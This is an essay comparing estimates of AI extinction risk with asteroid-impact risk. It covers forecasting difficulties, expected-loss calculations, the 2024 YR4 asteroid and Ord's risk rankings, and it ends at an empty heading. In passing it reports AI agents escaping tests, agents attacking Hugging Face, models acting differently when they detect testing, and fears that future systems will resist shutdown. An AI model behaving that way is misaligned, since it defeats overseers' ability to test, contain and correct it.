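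Insurers estimate a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers. They have to decide who counts as similar, but that choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For AI, people have tried using extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. None of these shows whether somebody will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers counting the deaths that AI has caused so far. There are too few for a good trend. Any trend would probably give a very low probability of extinction, but it would describe current AI, not the future systems that worry people.

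The count can also mislead in a more general way, through what Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the Lucretius problem in *Dark Speculation*, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They think the greatest difficulty with advanced AI is that analysts haven't thought of many of the possible disasters, and so can't assign them probabilities. They propose systematically writing and refining catastrophic scenarios and combining this with quantitative work. This should help with dangers nobody has listed, but someone still has to judge how likely each scenario is.

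Forecasters have slightly more past cases to draw on than they did when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. AI agents escaped from several tests during 2026, and investigators could count how often that happens and how quickly people regain control. Such records could eventually support a decent estimate of how often containment fails, but they would help very little in estimating the likelihood of the later steps from a failed sandbox to human extinction.

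Theory can sometimes give a probability without past cases, as with the one in six chance of rolling a six on a fair die. For asteroid impacts, scientists can combine physics with records of small impacts. There is no comparable theory for the future of AI, which depends on technical progress and on how governments and companies respond. Some people have tried to estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much less reliable than anything in the asteroid calculations, and it doesn't address loss of control.

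Without cases or a theory, forecasters have to use their judgement, and their judgements vary widely. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written explanations, they found speculation that anyone might come up with. One idea was that AI might cool the planet to help its computers run faster, and accidentally wipe out humanity.

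### Why a forecast of extinction can't earn a score

The usual reason to trust a forecaster is a good track record, but someone who is excellent at predicting elections may be no better than anyone else at forecasting something that has never happened. Skill at forecasting rare events is also hard to measure, because overestimating their probability hardly changes an ordinary accuracy score.

Suppose one forecaster thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and another thinks it is 0.01% a year. Ten years go by and nothing happens. The probability of ten quiet years is

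0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 if the first is right, and 0.9999¹⁰ ≈ 0.999 if the second is right.

Both forecasters expected a quiet decade, so a quiet decade is little evidence against either of them. Someone who began by giving each an even chance of being right should now favour the second only slightly, by about 52.5% to 47.5%. The quiet would have to last about 300 years for the evidence to favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1. These figures assume that the risk is the same every year. Hinton and Bengio expect the danger to come from systems that don't exist yet, so a few peaceful years before those systems arrive are even weaker evidence.

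In a more general version of this argument, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that she never reports less than 1%. The first is better, but the two forecast different sets of events, so luck affects their scores far more than the difference in skill does. To be 95% confident that the better forecaster would score better, you would need around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

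I think this makes the problem look worse than it is. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly a thousand questions would be enough if all of them were about events with a true probability below 1%. A determined organisation could ask that many, and the institute is already working on better methods for low probabilities. It could then find out who tends to overestimate the probability of rare events in general, but not who overestimates the risk from superintelligence, because skill at forecasting floods or bank failures may not carry over.

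Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under some scoring rules, there is also no limit to the penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a figure near the top of her range.

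These suspicions are reasonable, but the one about forecasters gets only limited support from the tournament, where 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Narayanan and Kapoor also deliberately leave aside most reasons why estimates might be too low. They say that only people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their numbers. Someone can accept this view of the burden of proof without believing that the true risk is lower than the estimates.

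### Deciding without a number anyone trusts

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Hickman argues that probabilities are useful even for unique events in the distant future, and that they can help governments. Stating beliefs as numbers also makes it possible to track who turns out to be right about AI progress.

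A further reply is that decisions imply a probability whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a safety measure costs C, a catastrophe would do harm H, and the measure would remove a fraction r of the risk. If a government cares only about average costs and benefits, the measure is worthwhile when

p × r × H > C, or p > C / (r × H)

where p is the probability of the catastrophe without the measure. Say that the measure costs $100 billion and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that does $100 trillion of harm. It is worthwhile if p is above 0.2%. A minister who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if she refuses on principle to give a number. (She might instead doubt that the measure would work, which is a different argument and often a better one.)

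With these invented costs, both of the tournament's groups would accept the measure, since the superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the experts' 12% are both well above 0.2%. But if the measure were to stop AI development and cost $5 trillion, p would have to be above 10%, so only the experts would accept it. Precise numbers matter most for the most expensive policies, which are also the policies for which Narayanan and Kapoor least want them used.

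They object to such policies partly on moral grounds. They hold that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, and a formula doesn't make the belief less controversial. This is a serious objection to a ban on AI development, but it is less decisive than it sounds, because a government that lets companies go ahead also imposes whatever risk there is on people who never agreed to it.

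They propose instead that governments choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Their essay doesn't name any such policies, but stronger protection against hacking is a plausible example, since it would help against both criminals and escaped AI agents. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk of extinction.

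A reader commenting on the essay asked how they could know that. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about which policies raise it. The reader also wanted policies to be helpful on balance if the risk is high, and the proposal has difficulty meeting that condition. Better computer security is a good idea whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%, but at 10% it may be far from enough. A government that adopts only measures nobody could regret is relying on the higher estimates being wrong.

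## How likely is a catastrophic asteroid impact, and how is that known?

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet this century at about one in a million. Most of the evidence for this figure comes from counts of things such as craters and asteroids. The estimate also relies on an untested judgement about how well humanity would cope with a huge impact.

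### Craters and telescopes

Because the Moon has no weather to wear its craters away, scientists can work out how often something hit a patch of its surface by counting the craters there and dating rocks from the same area. Earth's record is poorer because water and the movement of its plates have destroyed most of its craters, but geologists have identified more than 170, according to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010). About 50,000 years ago, an iron meteorite only about 40 metres wide made a crater in Arizona about 1.2 km across.

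Astronomers estimate the present danger by searching for near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits come close to Earth's. The catalogue of near-Earth asteroids passed 40,000 in November 2025. heise online's *Planetary Defense* reports that 877 of them are more than 1 km across and another 11,479 are over 140 metres.

Astronomers can also estimate how many large asteroids they have missed, the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some and seeing how many they catch again. If 95 of the next 100 large asteroids a telescope detects are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 95% complete. Some asteroids are harder to see than others, especially those that appear close to the Sun, so astronomers use computer models to correct for this.

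They then need the chance that any one object will hit Earth. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated five million objects on realistic orbits and followed each for 150 years. Three of them hit Earth:

3 / (5,000,000 × 150) = 4 × 10⁻⁹ impacts per object per year

They estimated that about 22,800 real objects are at least 140 metres across, which gives one impact about every 11,000 years. Because this rate is based on only three hits, statistical uncertainty alone means the true interval could be anywhere from roughly 4,000 to 50,000 years. Two other recent studies they cite imply one every 25,000 years.

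The table below combines their results with figures from the National Academies' *Origins, Worlds, and Life* (2023) and from the physicist Mark Boslough (2024, in *The threat from cosmic flotsam*). The interval for 1 km asteroids is from Sky at Night Magazine's *These are NASA's top 5 biggest asteroid threats*.

| Size of asteroid | Average interval between impacts | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|
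| 20 m | 50–100 years | Injuries from the blast (about 1,600 people at Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013) |
| 40–80 m | 500 to a few thousand years | Could destroy a city (flattened 2,000 km² of forest at Tunguska, Siberia, in 1908) |
| 140 m or more | 11,000–25,000 years | Devastation of a region |
| 1 km or more | 500,000 years | Effects on the whole world |
| 10 km | 100 million years | Mass extinction, as with the dinosaurs |

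### From a rate to a probability

Impacts don't arrive on a schedule, so an average interval of a million years doesn't mean that Earth is safe for a million years after each one. If the rate is steady, the probability of at least one impact in a period of t years is

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

where T is the average interval. When t is much shorter than T, this is very close to t divided by T. One impact per million years therefore means a chance of 100 / 1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000, per century.

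The same division gives about 0.5% per century for an asteroid of at least 140 metres (taking an interval of 20,000 years), 1 in 5,000 for one of at least 1 km, and 1 in a million for one of 10 km. Division fails for the smallest asteroids in the table. If one hits every 50 years on average, division gives a probability of 200% per century, while the formula gives 86%.

These odds are for an impact somewhere on Earth. Nugent and colleagues found that an impact by an asteroid of at least 140 metres is more likely than a given person being struck by lightning. But most people would survive such an impact because they would be far from it.

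Humanity's survival is a rough check on these numbers. Our species has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction from natural causes had been 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been about two in a billion, so the risk must have been much lower. But the chance would have been 82% with a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, and about 99.8% with a risk of one in a million. We can't distinguish between these two risks from survival alone, which is why the craters and the catalogue are so useful.

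### What finding the asteroids changes

The long-run average is the right estimate for someone who knows nothing about where the asteroids are now. Once astronomers have tracked an asteroid for long enough, they can calculate its path for at least a century ahead and usually rule out a collision. They have found about 95% of the asteroids larger than 1 km, and none of those is a current threat. If the missing 5% are about as dangerous on average as the others were before anyone checked, the remaining risk is

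1/5,000 × 0.05 = 1/100,000 per century

Boslough compares this to looking both ways before crossing a street. Looking doesn't change whether a car is coming, but someone who sees that the road is clear can reasonably think the crossing is safer than average.

Comets with very long orbits are an exception, because most of them have been far from the Sun for as long as people have had telescopes. The National Research Council estimated that they make up no more than about 1% of the total threat. Their share of the remaining threat grows as astronomers rule out impacts by known asteroids.

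The catalogue is much less complete for smaller objects. Nugent and colleagues estimate that discoveries so far would reduce the risk from objects of 140 metres and up by only 38 to 55%. The European Space Agency estimates in *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* that about 30% of asteroids between 100 and 300 metres have been found.

Ord's figure also depends on what a large impact would do to people. If one in ten impacts by an asteroid larger than 1 km would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, multiplying that by the remaining risk of 1 in 100,000 gives one in a million. This calculation is an illustration, not Ord's own derivation, and telescopes can't test the one-in-ten assumption. Dust and smoke could darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world, but researchers have to estimate these effects from volcanic eruptions, nuclear tests and traces of ancient impacts. *Some thoughts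 on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning not to treat his numbers as precise or completely objective. He means his estimates, including 1 in 10 for AI, to show the right order of magnitude.

In September 2026, Broad and Metz reported in *AI could possibly end humanity* that NASA puts the risk of an impact that would endanger human existence this century at "essentially zero". NASA also calculates that people are very probably safe for at least 1,000 years. Ord's estimate of one in a million is essentially zero for most purposes, so he and NASA don't really disagree.

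### The asteroid that reached 3%

In December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid probably 40 to 90 metres across. According to the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025), the probability that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 was 1.2% on 27 January 2025 and peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. It had fallen to 0.28% by 20 February, according to Sky at Night Magazine, and was 0.004% on 23 February.

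At its peak, the impact risk from asteroid 2024 YR4 was the greatest in recorded history, according to *'That's impact probability zero folks!' Earth safe from 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4*. That risk put the asteroid at level 3 on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to rank possible impacts.

Nobody had made a mistake. A few weeks of observations leave some doubt about an asteroid's orbit, and over eight years that doubt grows into a long stretch of space where the asteroid might be. Imagine that the stretch is a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely, and that Earth lies somewhere on it. Earth is about 12,700 km across, so the chance of a hit is

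12,700 / 1,000,000 ≈ 1.3%

New observations then shorten the line to 400,000 km. If Earth is still on it, the chance goes up to 12,700 / 400,000, or about 3.2%. If Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero. (These numbers are invented and ignore Earth's gravity, but they come out close to the real ones.)

The rise is evidence for an impact, because the new observations could have ruled one out and didn't. But the first forecast of 1.3% had already allowed for this rise. There was a 40% chance that Earth would still be on the shorter line, where the chance of impact would be 3.2%, and 40% of 3.2% is 1.3%. Even at 3.2%, the next few observations are very likely to rule out an impact. About 97 out of 100 asteroids with a 3% chance of hitting should miss.

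The same thing had happened with Apophis, an asteroid almost 300 metres wide. In December 2004 astronomers thought it had a small chance of hitting Earth in 2029, but later observations ruled that out.

The 2024 YR4 case also tested the official procedures, which NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) called an "invaluable opportunity". The warning network issues a notification when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth, and the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs passes it to member states. A second group, made up of space agencies, considers sending a spacecraft if the object is larger than 50 metres and the chance is above 1%, according to ESA's *Risky asteroids*. Astronomers planned to measure 2024 YR4 with the James Webb Space Telescope to find out whether it was above the 50-metre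 limit. The NASA article gave the asteroid a 1.7% chance of hitting the Moon instead of Earth.

After early April 2025, the asteroid would be too faint to observe until 2028. If the chance of impact had still been 3% in April, governments would have had to either start building a spacecraft for a collision that would probably never happen, or wait three years and leave only about four for the whole mission.

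### Surveys, a test and a new telescope

Planetary defence means finding dangerous asteroids and comets and deflecting them if needed. It begins with sky surveys. NASA pays for the two main ones, the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona and Pan-STARRS in Hawaii. The National Academies expected existing telescopes to find only about half of the objects larger than 140 metres over the next decade. The new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile will help, but it would take decades to raise that share to 90% even if it were used only for this search.

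NASA plans to find more asteroids with NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect the heat they give off. An ordinary telescope detects reflected sunlight, so it can't easily distinguish a small, bright asteroid from a large, dark one. NASA (2023) expects NEO Surveyor to raise the share found above 90% within about a decade of its launch. The National Academies' report gives the launch date as 2026, but NASA's plan gives it as 2028. In October 2026, NASA (2026) was still building the spacecraft and had just got its sunshade ready.

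Finding an asteroid on a collision course is only useful if people can respond. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft, DART (Double Asteroid Redirection Test), into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit by 33 minutes and changed its speed by 2.6 millimetres per second.

A change that small adds up to about 80 km a year, or 800 km in a decade. For an asteroid orbiting the Sun, the effect is up to about three times as large, because a push along its path also changes how long each orbit takes. A DART-sized push would still need about 25 years to move a similar asteroid by the radius of the Earth. A heavier spacecraft, or several spacecraft, could do it sooner, but astronomers want to find asteroids decades ahead because deflection is so slow. If they find a small one too late to deflect it, the best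 remaining option is to evacuate the area it would hit.

DART showed that the method works on one asteroid, but another might be looser or more solid. ESA has sent the Hera spacecraft to study what the collision did to Dimorphos.

The National Academies put NASA's planetary defence budget at more than $160 million a year in 2023, about two cents for each person on Earth. NASA's total budget for 2026 is $24.4 billion, according to Dreier's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (2026). The White House proposed cutting the total by 23% for 2027, and NASA's science budget by 46%. Among other missions, it wanted to stop funding OSIRIS-APEX, a $200 million project to study Apophis when it passes Earth in 2029, according to *Trump's NASA cuts would leave U of A asteroid mission dead*. In November, a Senate subcommittee recommended $24.9 billion for NASA instead, according to Smith's *Senate Appropriations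 CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (2026).

### Why governments pay for it

The case for the first big survey came from expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Boslough describes a 1994 study by Clark Chapman and David Morrison, who assumed that an impact big enough to affect the whole world would kill a quarter of humanity. About 5.6 billion people were alive then. With one such impact every 500,000 years, the average comes to

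0.25 × 5.6 billion / 500,000 = 2,800 deaths a year

which is close to their own estimate of a few thousand. There is no direct evidence that an asteroid has ever killed anybody, so the average comes almost entirely from disasters that hardly ever happen. Since the largest asteroids accounted for most of the risk, and were also the fewest and the easiest to see, it made sense to look for them first. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of those larger than 1 km.

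Boslough estimates that the surveys may have cut the expected toll to about 100 deaths a year. He adds that newer simulations suggest smaller asteroids could do more damage than scientists used to think, which may offset part of that reduction.

In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects larger than 140 metres by 2020. NASA missed the deadline, which the National Academies blame on a lack of money. They still defend the goal because, although an impact is unlikely in any one year, the consequences would be so serious that it is prudent to prepare. The NSTC's *National Preparedness Strategy for Near-Earth Object Hazards and Planetary Defense* (2023), written for the White House, adds that early detection gives people the best chance of preventing deaths.

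The present budget also passes a rough cost-benefit test. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, roughly the value US regulators use, preventing 100 expected deaths a year is worth $1 billion. Spending $160 million is then worthwhile if it removes at least 16% of the remaining risk. Completing the survey and preparing to deflect any dangerous asteroids it finds could plausibly reduce the risk by that much.

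The result depends on counting deaths worldwide, though. Only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so a government that counted only American deaths would value the whole remaining risk at about $40 million a year, a quarter of what it spends. It would need another reason to justify that spending, such as the damage to property or a special concern about very large disasters.

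## Does AI belong with low-probability hazards that merit modest mitigation?

AI belongs in the same class as asteroids only if its risk is about as low as theirs, and few people who give a number put it that low. Even the figure attributed to Yann LeCun, under 0.01%, has an upper limit 100 times Toby Ord's estimate of one in a million for asteroids and comets this century. AI also differs from asteroids in that it may behave differently when monitored, and companies can earn money from work that raises the risk.

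### Three arguments that mention asteroids

People have used asteroids to argue for ignoring AI, for spending a little on it, and for treating it as an emergency.

The argument for ignoring AI risk usually goes back to LeCun. *List of p(doom) values*, maintained by the campaign group PauseAI, sums up his view as "less likely than an asteroid", and the figure of under 0.01% has circulated next to his name since at least April 2024. In September 2026, however, Axios reported that he said any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This is a much weaker claim, because Ord thinks nuclear war is 1,000 times as likely as an asteroid to cause an existential catastrophe, so a risk could be far below the nuclear one and still far above the asteroid one.

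"Less likely than an asteroid" also needs a size. On the long-run average, an asteroid more than 1 km across has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of hitting Earth in a century. That is 0.02%, so a risk under 0.01% really is lower. But most people would probably survive such an impact, and astronomers have already ruled out most of the asteroids that could cause one. Ord's figure is a better match because it covers only impacts that would ruin humanity's prospects for good:

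0.01% / 0.0001% = 100

LeCun may believe that the true risk is one in a billion, since "under 0.01%" allows for that. He would then be right to put AI below asteroids, but the published figure doesn't show that the risk is that low.

A milder argument is that AI is one remote hazard among many, so society should study it, make some preparations and otherwise carry on. Broad and Metz come close to this when they list AI with killer asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and eruptions from the sun, and describe the main difficulty as keeping such threats in perspective. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told them that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. For example, he said, people think flying is more dangerous than driving, when it is safer. Accident records for both kinds of travel support that comparison. AI has no similar record, so although its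 novelty may lead people to overestimate the risk, nobody can show that they do.

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) uses an asteroid to argue for an emergency response to AI. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers have found a large asteroid on its way, and that half of them give it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He would expect humanity to rush to deflect it. He writes that half of AI researchers give AI at least the same chance of causing extinction, yet the response has been denial, mockery and resignation. His title comes from a film in which astronomers can't get anyone to take an approaching asteroid seriously. As Futurism points out, the film's asteroid was a metaphor for climate change. That makes it a better fit for AI than a real asteroid, because people cause climate change, as they would an AI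 catastrophe.

Tegmark overstates the survey he cites. The 2022 median was 10% only on the question about losing control of AI, which covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The median for AI advances in general had reached 10% by the 2024 survey, so his number is now easier to defend than his use of the word "extinction".

His argument about what a 10% chance should mean is stronger. Space agencies consider sending a spacecraft when an asteroid over 50 metres wide has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth, and an asteroid of that size threatens a city at most. Anyone who approves of that rule can doubt the 10% estimate, but can't call a 10% chance of extinction too small to act on. Astronomers would all work from the same observations and get nearly the same answer, whereas the researchers' 10% is the middle of a very wide range of estimates. If half of all astronomers said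 10% and many of the rest said almost zero, the sensible first step would be to find out why, though people would probably start work on the spacecraft in the meantime.

Asteroids also come up in arguments about timing. In 2016 Andrew Ng compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The blog post *Munk AI debate* answers this kind of objection with a giant meteor due in 2123, which everyone would still call an existential threat. Stuart Russell has made a similar point with an asteroid due in 2069. Both are right that a distant date is no reason to wait if preparations take decades, but both examples assume that the collision is certain. (Elon Musk's remark that AI will hit people "like an asteroid", which Fortune (2023) reported, says nothing about the odds.)

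### The odds converted into deaths

Multiplying each probability by the number of people alive makes the differences easier to see. The table uses a world population of 8.2 billion, slightly below the present figure, and assumes that everyone dies if the catastrophe happens.

| Probability | Whose figure, and for what | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Ord: existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet, this century | 8,200 |
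| 0.01% | LeCun's reported ceiling for AI, no period given | 820,000 |
| 0.38% | Median superforecaster in 2022: extinction by AI by 2100 | 31 million |
| 1% | The level Yoshua Bengio calls unacceptable | 82 million |
| 5% | Median AI researcher in 2023: extinction or permanent disempowerment, no period given | 410 million |
| 10% | Evan Hubinger's minimum: extinction by AI within a decade | 820 million |

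Gowers used the same method to value a small reduction in the risk. The catastrophe will either happen or not, so the actual death toll will not be 8,200, but expected deaths are still useful for comparing risks and deciding what a precaution is worth.

The rows differ in more than probability. The researchers' 5% includes futures in which people lose control and nobody dies, so 410 million is too high as a count of deaths. An existential catastrophe in Ord's sense can also leave survivors. The rows also cover different periods, which matters even more. Ord's 8,200 expected deaths are spread over a century, or 82 a year, while Hubinger's 820 million fall within a decade, or 82 million a year. Hubinger's risk is 100,000 times the asteroid risk by the totals in the table, but a million times as large by the yearly figures. About 60 million people now die each year from all causes, so somebody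 of average age and health who believes Hubinger's number should consider AI a bigger threat to their life over the next ten years than everything else combined.

### Where Ord ranks AI

Ord's 2020 book covers several existential risks on the same scale, which makes it the most convenient place to compare AI with other hazards. In February 2024 he gave a talk about how the four largest had changed:

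| Risk | Chance of existential catastrophe in 100 years (2020) | Direction of change (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| AI with goals that conflict with ours | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | Not covered |

Ord usually rounds to the nearest factor of ten, so the gap between AI and pandemics may not mean much, but the gap between AI and asteroids is far too large for rounding to explain. Dividing his AI estimate by 1,000 would bring it down to LeCun's reported ceiling, which is still 100 times Ord's estimate for asteroids. However, the AI figure is Ord's judgement, whereas astronomers can check most of what goes into the asteroid figure. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* also finds it ambiguous what he is estimating under "unaligned AI".

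Others would rank the risks differently. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who used to run the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that if he had to worry about either an AI or a virus escaping from a laboratory and killing millions, he would choose the virus, "no contest". His view and Ord's could be compatible, because Etzioni was comparing accidents that kill millions and Ord was comparing permanent disasters.

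In September 2026, Broad and Metz described Ord's update as a recent blog post, but it matches his 2024 talk, published as *The Precipice Revisited*. He gave no new numbers because none of his estimates had changed much. He thought climate risk was lower, partly because the world was no longer on the worst path for emissions and partly because scientists had narrowed the range of warming they expect from emissions. He thought nuclear risk was higher after Russia invaded Ukraine. The last treaty limiting American and Russian weapons was also due to expire in 2026, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace, had withdrawn.

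On AI, he welcomed new interest from governments and worried about the race between the biggest technology companies. He had mixed views about the technology itself. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents trained to beat an opponent. Language models weren't agents by nature and had read a vast amount about human values. He also thought their abilities might plateau near the human level because they learned from human text.

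Part of that reassurance no longer holds, because companies now build agents out of language models, and a large group of those agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It is less clear whether the models will level off. The Royal Society mathematicians put them on a par with the best humans in many parts of mathematics, which is not yet far beyond people.

In an interview that Wiblin recorded on 2 July 2026, shortly before the attack, Ord said he expects at least one blatant error per hour of conversation with the best models. His median date for transformative AI, meaning systems able to take over the world, is 2038, and he doubts that AI improving itself will cause an intelligence explosion. He still wants a moratorium on superintelligence. He had also told The Generalist that the chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe this century, from all causes, was roughly one in six, the same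 total as in his book. So he expects powerful AI later than many insiders do, but he rates its risk far above that of asteroids.

### Asteroids don't react

Unlike an asteroid, an AI system may respond to the measures people take against it. Some models already behave differently when they detect a test, whereas watching an asteroid does not change its orbit, and Dimorphos did nothing to counter NASA's push.

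The information scientist Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula for risk:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

One formula for risk multiplies hazard (how likely the dangerous event is), exposure (what it could harm) and vulnerability (how much of that it would destroy). It suits asteroids well, and Chapman and Morrison's 1994 estimate of asteroid deaths multiplied the same three factors.

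Benthall thinks people who worry about AI have misidentified the hazard. In most stories about extinction, an engineered virus or a nuclear weapon kills people, so he would put more money into epidemiology and disarmament. He adds that if such a virus is possible, somebody may eventually invent it without AI's help.

This is a good argument for pandemic defences, which would be useful even if AI turned out to be harmless. But a deadly virus invented in 2045 might do much less harm than one invented in 2030, if people used the time well. According to Ord, no vaccine had been developed in less than ten years before Covid, and then several were ready within one. He is also hopeful about machines that can detect an unknown germ by reading all the genetic material in a sample, and about cleaner air in buildings.

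Benthall's formula works less well for a loss of control over AI, because multiplying the three factors assumes that the hazard doesn't depend on the vulnerability. That holds for an asteroid, which is no more likely to hit a city that lacks an evacuation plan. But a capable AI system trying to get its way would look for weak defences, so putting all resources into one defence might only lead it to choose another method. Benthall does take this danger seriously enough to suggest studying the weak points in AI's supplies of energy and components, in case people need to cut them off.

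In some respects, AI is an easier problem than asteroid impact. Engineers can make a thousand copies of a model, change each one slightly, and see what happens, whereas NASA has tested deflection once, on one asteroid. Engineers can also influence what a system tries to do before releasing it. For now, as Broad and Metz note, companies can turn their systems off, though some experts worry that future systems will resist shutdown.

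### Somebody has to build it

The biggest difference between the two risks is that asteroids already exist, but superintelligence would have to be built. Humanity could therefore avoid the catastrophe by not building it, which would require no new technology. The people who build it also impose a risk on everyone else, whereas nobody is to blame for an asteroid.

That should make AI easier to deal with than an asteroid, but companies and governments each have something to gain from being first with advanced AI, whereas everyone has the same interest in stopping an asteroid. Tegmark writes that no player can pause alone. His list of bad arguments includes "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first", which applies the argument for winning the AI race to an asteroid.

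Ord thinks a deal between the United States and China is more plausible than people assume. The hard part is checking that the other side keeps its word. He points out that during the Cold War, the two superpowers sawed bombers in half and left the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. Governments could perhaps similarly destroy equal numbers of AI chips, or use chips that report their location. He admits that verification might be impossible, but thinks many people who say it is have spent less than a day on the question.

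He also thinks people underrate moral norms. A century ago, intellectuals generally expected societies to breed superior humans as soon as they knew how. Societies now know a good deal about how to do it, but mostly don't want to. Unlike the risk from asteroids, the risk from AI might be reduced by similar norms against reckless research, though the commercial rewards for AI are far larger.

Tegmark assumes that an approaching asteroid would bring people together, and Ord used to think something similar. Covid made him more doubtful, because people united at first but split along the usual political lines after a few months. Broad and Metz also write that humanity "might well unite", but they don't mention what happened during Covid. People didn't stay united for even a year against a disease that was already killing them, so a disputed forecast about AI is unlikely to unite them for longer.

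### Telescopes have no equivalent

Better observations of an asteroid nearly always settle whether it will hit. For 2024 YR4, they did so within five days of the risk peaking. Ord distinguishes lowering a risk from discovering that it was always low. Telescopes let us discover that the risk was low, and finding 95% of the largest asteroids removed most of the remaining risk before anyone had deflected an asteroid.

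Evidence about AI is much harder to interpret than evidence about asteroids. Bengio thought the attack on Hugging Face confirmed his fears, while LeCun saw a badly made sandbox. More incidents like it could easily leave both men's views unchanged. Geoffrey Irving, one of the insiders Palisade interviewed, sums up the difficulty in the title of his essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026). If he is right, waiting for better evidence is dangerous with superintelligence, even though it is sensible with asteroids. But people could also use his claim to dismiss any reassuring result, which makes it more important to decide in advance what evidence would count.

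Scientists can learn about large asteroid impacts by counting small ones, because they know roughly how much rarer the large ones are. Harford describes a project involving Philip Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast AI disasters ranging from a thousand deaths to the deaths of 10% of humanity. One hope is that the smaller disasters, which people can observe, will help them judge the larger ones. But nobody knows how the frequency of small AI disasters relates to that of large ones. A hundred data breaches might mean that extinction is close, or that companies are about to improve their security.

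The project's forecasters, which are language models, put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%, so AI could account for more than half of that risk. Asteroids account for almost none of it. At a rate of one impact every 500,000 years, the chance of a 1 km asteroid hitting Earth in the next 24 years is about 0.005%, and it is lower still after excluding the asteroids astronomers have ruled out. The models may mostly repeat what people have written, but their estimates at least suggest that people don't usually write about an AI catastrophe as if it were as unlikely as an asteroid impact.

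### What caution gives up

Looking for asteroids has almost no drawback besides its cost, whereas slowing AI down could mean losing new medicines, cheaper goods and help with other dangers. Tegmark lists this objection as "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable", and answers that superintelligence will be valuable only if it shares our goals. That is a fair answer to anyone who wants to build it regardless, but it doesn't settle how long to wait.

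Suppose that advanced AI would prevent one in ten of the 60 million deaths that happen each year. A one-year delay would then cost six million lives. For the delay to save more lives than it costs, it would have to reduce the risk of extinction by at least

6 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07 percentage points

If the risk is 10%, removing less than a hundredth of it is enough to justify the delay. If the risk is 1%, the delay needs to remove about 7% of that risk, which is possible but far from certain, since a year helps only if researchers learn something in it. If the risk is 0.01%, no delay can be worthwhile, because removing all of the risk would save only 820,000 expected lives. LeCun's opposition to slowing down therefore makes sense if his low estimate is right.

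These numbers are invented, and they leave out future generations. Including them would strengthen the case for delay. The calculation also treats the benefits as immediate, which Ord doubts. He thinks even a superintelligent system might begin like a brilliant graduate who has never had a job, and take six months to 20 years to match experienced people, depending on the work. The calculation applies only to policies that hold AI back. Research on how to control AI, better laboratory security and independent inspections sacrifice very little of its benefits.

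### How much is modest?

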